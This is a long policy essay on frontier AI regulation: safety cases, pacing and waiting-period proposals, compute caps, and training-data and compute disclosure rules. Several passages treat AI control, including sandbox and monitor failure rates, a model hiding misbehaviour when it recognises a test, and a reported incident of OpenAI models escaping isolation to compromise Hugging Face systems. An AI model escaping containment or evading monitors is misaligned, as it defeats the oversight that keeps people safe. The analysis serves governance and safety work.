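OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes a duty that would apply in the middle of development. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

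A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model will not copy its weights out of the company during training", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes several kinds of argument. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the developer's controls would stop it from causing one, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one even though it could. The first argument stops working as models become more capable.

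An argument from control might start with tests suggesting that a model tries to copy its weights once in 10,000 tasks. Suppose the sandbox blocks 99 percent of attempts and monitoring catches 90 percent of the rest. If these layers fail independently, an attempt succeeds unnoticed once in 10 million tasks. A training run with a million tasks a day would then have one such failure every ten days, which is too many.

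The estimated number of unnoticed escapes rises if the layers fail together. A model capable of escaping the sandbox may also be able to evade the monitor. If the monitor caught none of the attempts that got past the sandbox, there would be one unnoticed escape a day. A reviewer should therefore spend more time checking the assumption that the layers fail independently than checking the individual percentages.

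A law that requires dangerous-capability tests should also set a standard for containing the model during them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal hacking tests and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

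OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides the company's precautions by stage. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse for release.

OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody designed. An aircraft engineer can test a wing until it breaks and rely on the next one to behave the same way, but a developer making a safety case during a training run is describing a model that will be different next week. The documentation would still be useful if it made staff write down in advance what would lead them to stop the run.

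### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI proposed a similar condition for the whole industry on 30 November. Altman and Brockman asked for proof of safeguards at each capability threshold and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved.

The first threshold would depend on monitorability, whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Testers could measure this by giving a model a task that tempts it to break a rule, then counting how often a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions detects a violation. If the industry required monitors to catch 95 percent of violations, a company whose new model scored 80 percent would have to improve its monitoring or train the model differently before building a stronger one.

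This has an advantage over a pure capability threshold, because it stops a company when oversight starts to fail, however capable the model is by then. But a high catch rate would not prove that oversight works, because a model that recognises the test might hide its misbehaviour better outside it.

Constantin notes that the post does not give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe a penalty. OpenAI suggests perplexity as a common measure of progress but gives no number. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Until somebody supplies these details, a company could accept both principles without changing what it does.

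Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same. This commits OpenAI to a position that critics can quote later. OpenAI's *Our principles* also anticipates periods when the company will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. The company has promised concrete policy proposals for pacing and expects them to combine joint action by developers with government measures.

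### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposals from the same day are closer to a bill. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, describe five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and it publicly discloses serious incidents.
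2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine every frontier model for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
3. Embedded evaluators check the company's safety practices from inside.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement or understanding.
5. Capability thresholds block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not improved to match.

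Under the principle on testing, the government could also block a commercial release, a training run or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project supports giving the government this power but doubts that any process can prevent contested judgement calls, given the state of risk assessment. He still prefers contested calls by the government to letting companies weigh the risks of their own work.

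These duties have different kinds of triggers. Risk assessments begin when training or internal use starts, which is easy to identify. The speed limit covers models with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones, so applying it requires a comparison. The capability thresholds would need numbers, and neither Amodei nor OpenAI has supplied any.

Amodei treats the five principles as a minimum. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should remain free to go further in most areas, and that a company should not escape liability for harm just because it complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. He is less convinced that the right choices can make the risks very small, which he thinks Amodei asserts without argument. If careful work at a moderately slower pace can't make superintelligence safe, developers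 who follow the five principles would document their work well but still build something very dangerous.

Their political prospects are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

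### What Anthropic does voluntarily

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security staff can use the model during this period, and that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

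The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its software for detecting misuse improves. Dozens of technical staff have moved from building models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

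Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that these steps came amid growing criticism of the company from people who work on AI safety. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Investors seemed untroubled by the delay, since the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement.

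Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. While pretraining waits, the company can still run experiments, improve existing models and develop better methods for the next run.

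Both can be right because they measure different things. Anthropic gave its engineers six more weeks to secure the weights before a new model exists, while the rest of the world gained a few days to prepare. The six weeks are worth having even if the model's successors arrive almost on schedule.

### How much time a waiting period gains

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links Anthropic's shorter wait of 14 days to investor pressure to keep up in the race. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that the company is six generations of Claude away from losing control and that all progress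 stops during each wait. Even under those assumptions, the waits would delay the loss of control by only 6 × 14 = 84 days.

Researchers would still make progress during a waiting period, because they would keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 20 percent faster. During a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it loses about 10 days per generation. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the company loses 30 days. The delay is therefore small while AI contributes modestly to research, and much larger when each generation greatly accelerates the next. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself so have little reason to oppose a waiting period.

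The delays also compound, since each late model makes the next one later. Lifland's group has modelled the total effect, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI):

| Measure | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
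|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that his figures are medians of wide distributions. Still, the estimates suggest that the proposal falls short of Amodei's aim. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In the model that Gould and Bostock used, each day of a 60-day wait adds about 2.1 days of delay. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably need to be longer, because the gain per day is already lower for the 60-day wait than for the 14-day one.

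Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model, but Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. Suppose the law treats a gain of five points on a capability index as significant. A company could train three updates, each two points better than the last, and use each in research immediately, even though the third is six points better than the original model. The drafters could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that completed a waiting period, instead of with the one just before it.

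### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the American government to slow frontier AI development without waiting for other countries. The government would start with the simplest and move to the more demanding ones as it learned how to run them.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies would still earn money. They might generate large amounts of training data before the pause began, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until the government can supervise slower progress.

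After that, the government could set minimum shares for how companies use their compute. The group suggests 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. A company that now uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research, like the one in Larsen and Dean's example, would have to cut that share almost thirteenfold. The group expects some safety research to improve capabilities too and counts this as another 5 percent, so the effective cut would be a little over sixfold.

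A company could try to get around the customer share by selling compute to an outside firm and buying back training data the firm made with it. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Auditors inside the company would check that the customers were real. If penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient.

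Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the 25 percent set aside for safety, which avoids a difficult judgement about which research counts as safety research. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay for all the work, and its competitors would get the benefit. But the requirement may discourage companies from testing their most advanced methods, whose safety matters most. The group would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold particular details, and would start the share at about 5 percent while the rules were being worked out.

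An alternative to compute shares is to let companies use a model in their AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a much longer version of Amodei's wait. The public would probably have access to a model before the company's own researchers could use it to build a successor, which is the reverse of the usual order. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. Compared with compute shares, it would allow faster progress at first but slow progress more at high levels of capability, where the group thinks extra time is most valuable.

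Auditors would need to decide when a model was helping with AI research. Fixing a bug in the payroll system would not count, but fixing the software that schedules training runs probably would. Exemptions for testing and safety work would be sensible, but companies could use them to avoid oversight of other work.

In August, the group's ideal option was to cap each company's assessed risk at about 1 percent per month. The government would take a weighted average of several assessors' estimates, using the same weights for every company. To keep its assessed risk down, a company might prepare for the possibility that a training run produces a more capable model than expected, or withdraw a model that staff had caught trying to escape its controls.

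Risk accumulates under a monthly ceiling. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every month, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99<sup>54</sup>, or 42 percent, after 18 months and 66 percent after three years. A country that slowed down could therefore take a larger total risk while still obeying the rule. The ceiling would have to fall as the period lengthened, or the government could cap the total risk for the whole transition and let companies use it up slowly.

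The estimates are also unreliable, which is a larger problem. The group points out that METR's existing assessments don't give numerical risks. By December the group's members had moved away from this approach for now. Lifland disagrees with Amodei's plan to block models that lack matching safety improvements and prefers limits on research compute, which auditors can count. Risk estimates could still inform how strict those limits are, and an error there would do less damage than an error in a decision to shut a company down.

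The group would begin aggressive pacing at roughly the point where AI fully automates software engineering. It also warns that by the time people agree AI has reached that milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. The group recommends piloting the rules beforehand, especially a safety share of 5 to 20 percent. A pilot would also show whether companies can report their compute use accurately before much depends on those reports.

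### Competitors at home and abroad

In September Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to suit itself. One reason for suspicion is that fixed costs burden smaller companies more. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.04 percent of revenue at a company that brings in $50 billion and 20 percent at one that brings in $100 million.

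Limiting the rules to companies at or near the frontier, as Amodei proposes, would remove much of this burden from small firms, but it would not help a newcomer with enough money to reach the frontier. The AI Futures Project's requirement that developers devote 70 percent of their compute to customers would be especially hard on such a company, because a developer training its first model has no customers. The law would have to exempt newcomers until they approached the frontier, or let them rent the unused share to others.

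Waiting periods and caps can work against the leading companies. The company with the best model has the most to lose from leaving it idle, and its competitors can catch up while it waits. This makes it less likely that leading companies are proposing such rules purely to protect their position, but it explains why they won't adopt the full versions alone. Amodei argues that even if most companies behave safely, a single one that doesn't can put the public at risk. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do.

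Foreign developers can catch up too. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China in raw capability. If Gould and Bostock are right, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. That could use up half to all of the US lead, assuming China continued at its previous speed.

That assumption is probably too pessimistic. Chinese companies make some of their progress by training on the outputs of American models (distillation) and by adopting American algorithms, so they would also slow down if there were fewer new American models to learn from. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their weights from a determined state, so a faster race might mainly give China better models to steal. A period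 of slower development and much stronger security could even leave the United States further ahead.

Amodei would protect the American lead with tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, blocks on Chinese access to foreign data centres, better security and action against distillation. Lifland thinks this would not gain enough time, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead. He therefore sees domestic rules as only a start and thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

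As a fallback, the group would have the United States speed up again if China is about to take the lead. The American government would then need to know how capable China's unreleased models were, without having evaluators inside the companies that built them.

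## What must be disclosed about compute and training data

A regulator can't enforce a waiting period or a cap on research compute without knowing which models a company is training and how it uses its chips. A novelist may instead want to know whether a developer trained a model on her books, and a hospital that builds software on the model may want to know whether the training data included patients' records. Publishing everything would satisfy them all, but it would also show competitors how to build the model. Lawmakers have mostly responded with transparency tiers, which give each audience a different level of detail.

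| Audience | Compute | Training data | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Usually nothing | Types of source, main public datasets, most-copied websites, collection dates, use of customers' data and AI-generated data | Exact amounts, licensing contracts, total FLOP |
| Customers who build on the model | Hardware needed to run it, but no training total | Types of data and source, general cleaning methods | Number of tokens, how the developer chose the data |
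| Regulator | Total FLOP, chip-days, energy | Number of tokens, how the developer obtained and filtered the data | Usually the data itself, and the share of compute spent on each activity |
| Auditors on site | Job logs, locations, share spent on each activity | Internal records and samples | Weights, customers' private conversations |
| Foreign or international inspectors | Location of large clusters, number of chips, power use | Perhaps only answers to agreed questions | Methods, datasets, commercial plans |

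The entries for the public, customers and the regulator follow European law and its voluntary code of practice. Anthropic voluntarily gives METR some of the access listed for auditors. No international inspector yet has the access in the last row, which would need a treaty.

### The EU's public summary

The AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. This duty also applies to developers who release their models under open-source licences, and it starts far below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission uses 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, if the model can also generate language or turn text into images or video, according to a review of legal definitions of AI by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues.

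Developers must fill in a six-page template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". The Commission's *General FAQ* explains what it must contain. A developer gives the types of content and their size within broad ranges, lists the large public datasets and describes the private ones. For web pages, it names its crawlers (the programs that copy pages), says when they collected the data and lists the top 10 percent of domains. A small company lists the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The developer also states whether it used data from people using its products, describes AI-generated data, and explains how it handled copyright and removed illegal content. If it keeps training the model on new data, it must update the summary at least every six months.

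Suppose a developer copies pages from 5 million domains and lists 500,000 of them. A national newspaper can probably find its own name on the list. A small recipe blog may be among the other 4.5 million, but its owner has no way to tell. Even the newspaper doesn't learn which articles the developer used. The summaries give the size of the data in ranges so broad that Maynard, who built a database of the summaries, could only rank each type of data from 1 to 3.

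The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce it for a year, and few developers complied at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised OpenAI and Google for releasing GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only very brief descriptions of their data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found just five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had assessed 39 summaries and considered another 20 missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The lab has since found 80 summaries, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*.

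The threat of fines probably explains much of this increase, although developers also released more models. A company that fails to publish a summary risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Many of the summaries are still vague or incomplete, and they are hard to find. The lab's researchers came across those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. Models on sale before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027, by which time customers may have stopped using many of them.

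The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the Commission doesn't plan to audit the training content. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that it can instead act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. Most people who might complain have never seen the data, so they will spot a missing summary of it more easily than a false one.

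### Technical documentation in the EU

The AI Act also requires technical documentation, which contains the compute figures that the public summary lacks. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice use a standard *Model Documentation Form*, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. The table applies the form to the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which trains on 15 trillion tokens with 10,000 chips for 104 days. Each chip is assumed to use 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

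| Fact | Customers | National authorities | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 to 500 billion | 100 to 500 billion | 400 billion |
| Training compute | Nothing | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Training time | Nothing | 3 to 6 months | 104 days, or 1.04 million chip-days |
| Training tokens | Nothing | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Energy | Nothing | 35,000 megawatt-hours | 35,000 megawatt-hours |
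| Types of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AI Office can check the reported compute, chip-days and energy against each other. The compute matches the chip-days if the chips were in use 40 percent of the time. If the developer had reported only 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, to stay below the EU threshold, the same chip-days would imply that its expensive chips were in use only 10 percent of the time, which would look suspicious. But the developer supplies all three figures, so it could avoid suspicion by understating the chip-days and energy too.

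The form has no field for where the chips are, or for how the company divides its compute between research, training and serving customers. So the AI Office couldn't use it to enforce a cap on research compute.

Customers receive their version without asking. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) adds that signatories must provide up-to-date information within 14 days of a customer's request and keep old versions of the documentation for ten years. Authorities get the form only on request, and they must state a legal basis and a purpose, ask for no more than they need, and keep the answers confidential. This protects companies from speculative requests, but the AI Office has to suspect something before it can ask a useful question. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who led the European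 Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July.

Developers send the AI Office some information without being asked. For example, they must notify it within two weeks of a model passing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, after which they must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Signatories also send the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties only for models below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

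### California, New York and the repealed federal rule

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly about catastrophic risk. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and place the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a covered model, listing the model's intended uses, usage restrictions, supported languages and types of output. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report, describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24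 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours for incident reports and creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law requires a developer to publish its training compute or describe its training data. The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold also limits what the public learns about models. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were below that threshold, so SB 53 would not have required a transparency report for them, even though some advanced the frontier. OpenAI supports both laws and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, as steps towards a federal framework.

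California covers training data in a separate law, the Training Data Transparency Act, which applies to generative AI regardless of training compute. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers sources, collection dates, copyright, licences, personal information and AI-generated data. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic first complied with broad descriptions that revealed little about particular datasets. A developer can satisfy most of such a law with statements readers could have guessed, such as that it used public web pages, licensed material and data from users.

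The United States briefly had a federal rule that covered both compute and location. Until its repeal in January 2025, President Biden's executive order required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to the government, and owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if it could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second and had fast enough internal connections. At 40 percent use, such a cluster would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days, so the government would have known about it before anyone finished training a covered model on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers the order proof that officials can run such a scheme, although nobody tested whether the reports were accurate or complete.

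### What companies disclose now

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. Training data and compute were among the lowest-scoring subjects.

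| Company and model | Compute | How it acquired data | What the data contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 11% | 33% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 22% | 33% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 44% | 17% | 20% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 | 26% | 31% | 15% |

Google's score of 11 percent means it answered one of the nine compute questions. Nine of the 13 companies named their computing provider, which was probably the easiest question. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported training compute of 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2024 but left the figure out in 2025.

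The average score fell partly because the researchers replaced many questions, made others stricter and added companies that disclose little. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 percent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 percent a year earlier. The scores cover flagship models from May 2025, before the European duties began, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a measure of how well those duties work.

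Wan and colleagues see the gap between IBM and the rest as evidence that secrecy is largely a company's choice. That is partly true, but OpenAI would lose more than IBM by answering the same questions. IBM sells mainly to businesses that want to know what they are buying, and its models are so far behind the frontier that few rivals would pay much to learn how they were made.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal how the developer made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases with downloadable weights. None included the description of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

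### How disclosure could rise with milestones

European law already has two compute milestones for disclosure, the rough line at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>. A fuller scheme could require more detail, and share it with new readers, at each later milestone. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model follows pretraining immediately with reinforcement learning on the same chips, at the same speed. Training passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on day 29 and 10<sup>26</sup> on day 289. A month later, the finished model gains control of 23 of the 100 replica networks in the government's hacking test, above the threshold of 20.

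| Point | Compute | Training data | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days before training | Planned total, chips, site and dates | Planned types of source | Regulator |
| Day 29: 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Monthly total, chip-days and energy | Datasets, collection dates and licences | Regulator |
| Day 289: 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Split between pretraining, reinforcement learning and generating data | Sealed record of every dataset | Regulator and auditors; the public learns of the crossing |
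| Day 320: hacking threshold | The whole company's compute, by activity | Material about hacking, and any overlap with the test | Auditors in full, regulator in summary; the public and partner governments learn the score |
| Release | Total within a broad range | EU-style summary | Public and customers |

The first notice comes before any milestone, so that the regulator can tell if a developer crosses one without reporting it. The split of compute matters at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP because this model passes that threshold only if reinforcement learning compute is counted. After the hacking result, auditors would want to know whether the training data contained the test problems. If it did, the score of 23 might overstate what the model could do to a real network. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed this kind of overlap.

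A regulator can lift a halt or a waiting period if the danger turns out to be smaller than it seemed, but it can't make competitors forget a published number, so drafters should be careful with disclosure rules. It makes sense to widen the regulator's and auditors' access early and to publish later. At the 2.5-fold yearly improvement in training methods that Bengio and colleagues estimate, a two-year-old recipe needs about six times as much compute as a current one for the same result, so publishing a recipe after two years would harm the developer much less than publishing it immediately.

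### Trade secrets, lawsuits and theft

Harmless-looking figures can reveal more in combination. Compute, parameters and tokens are linked by the formula C = 6ND, so anyone who knows two of them can work out the third. If a developer published both 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 15 trillion tokens, a rival would calculate:

N = (3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>) / (6 × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters

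A rival who knew only that a model used between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of compute and between 10 and 100 trillion tokens of data could place its size anywhere from 17 billion to 1.7 trillion parameters. Broad ranges therefore protect the design while still showing which threshold a model has passed. The mixture of training data is probably more valuable than the amount, because developers find good mixtures through many expensive experiments. xAI went to court in December 2025 to challenge California's training-data law, arguing that it would force the company to give up trade secrets.

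Developers also worry about copyright. Anthropic settled one case brought by authors for $1.5 billion, and Wan and colleagues think continuing lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the largest European fine for a missing or inadequate summary would also be $1.5 billion. A company that expects a similar lawsuit may decide a vague summary is less risky, since a regulator is unlikely to start with the maximum fine.

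Fear of a lawsuit is a weaker reason for secrecy than fear of imitation. Trade-secret law protects methods that a company has worked to develop, while hiding a list of books it copied without permission mainly keeps the authors from finding out. One purpose of the EU summary is to help them find out. A developer does have a fair complaint if it used material lawfully but still has to fight many expensive cases because courts in different countries disagree about what is lawful.

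Disclosing some details could help criminals. A saboteur could use a data center's exact location and a description of its equipment, and a list of the websites used most heavily in training would show where someone might plant text to corrupt the next model.

Confidential filing answers many of these objections, because rivals don't see what the developer tells the AI Office. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from published documents if they explain the removal and keep the full version for five years. But a regulator that holds every developer's secrets becomes an attractive target for thieves, and a regulator with few staff may never read what it receives. Confidential filing also doesn't help the novelist. A trusted body could help her by holding an index of each developer's training data and telling authors whether their own works are in it, without publishing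 the rest.

### The argument for publishing all research

A METR employee argues for much more disclosure in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The post supports Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. Under the plan, everyone could see nearly everything that AI researchers see, including training code and model designs, and outsiders could run the same experiments. Weights would stay secret, even from the researchers, and so would customers' data.

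The argument comes from METR's experience writing its *Frontier Risk Report*. The evaluators had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific risk, so they couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. For months, only a few METR staff could see and discuss all the evidence. After the companies finished their redactions, a wider group could discuss it and raised many considerations the small group had missed.

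Open research would also make rules easier to enforce. If governments decided a training method was dangerous, scientists at rival companies could see whether anyone was using it, and they would have the knowledge and the motive to complain. Openness would also make it harder for a company to build a secret loyalty to itself into a model that armies or governments rely on.

The post acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most valuable companies to give up most of their intellectual property, and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. A fixed compute threshold would also go out of date even faster, because published methods would help developers everywhere, including in countries outside the agreement, build strong models with fewer operations. Plan A might manage this because it also controls compute, but a country that published everything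 without such controls would mostly be helping its competitors. The author expects to settle for something less open, based on outside auditors.

### What hardware can show about compute

Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check those figures. Ansari rates 20 hardware-based methods for governing compute, and the ones that work today are mostly the least precise.

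Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents, for how long and how much power the chips draw, because they need this for billing. A regulator could use these records to check the total compute a developer reports. The records don't cover chips that the developer owns, and a customer can split a training run across several cloud companies so that none of them sees all of it.

Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, and infrared cameras can detect the heat from one that nobody has declared. The 10,000 chips in the example would draw 14 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But a climate simulation can draw the same power as a training run, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would confuse the two.

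Software can do better by combining power use with network traffic and chip activity. In tests, it identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. But suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are training runs that its customers should have declared. If the software is 95 percent accurate on both kinds of job, it flags 95 of those runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms are false. The tests also used ordinary jobs, and researchers haven't shown how well the software detects training that a developer disguises as something else.

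The most direct method is a counter inside each chip that adds up the operations it performs. Nvidia's H100 chips already have such counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's basic software can interfere with them. Stronger designs place a separate security processor in a tamper-proof case between the chip and everything connected to it, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to use the new chips. If work began in January 2027, regulators could start relying on the counters sometime between mid-2032 and 2035. The AI Futures Project forecast in November that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

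Even a perfect compute counter could not distinguish training a hacking model from testing a safety method, because both use the same multiplications. A rule that caps research compute would therefore still need auditors to read job logs and talk to staff. Counters would also miss small changes to finished models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents, using too little compute for any plausible threshold to catch.

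Many countries would struggle to use even the simple methods. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found most weaker on verification and compliance than on setting up institutions.

### Why claims about training data are harder to check

Training requires buildings, chips and a lot of electricity, but the training text takes up little space. At about four bytes a token, 15 trillion tokens come to 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. A developer can copy, change or delete that text without anyone outside noticing.

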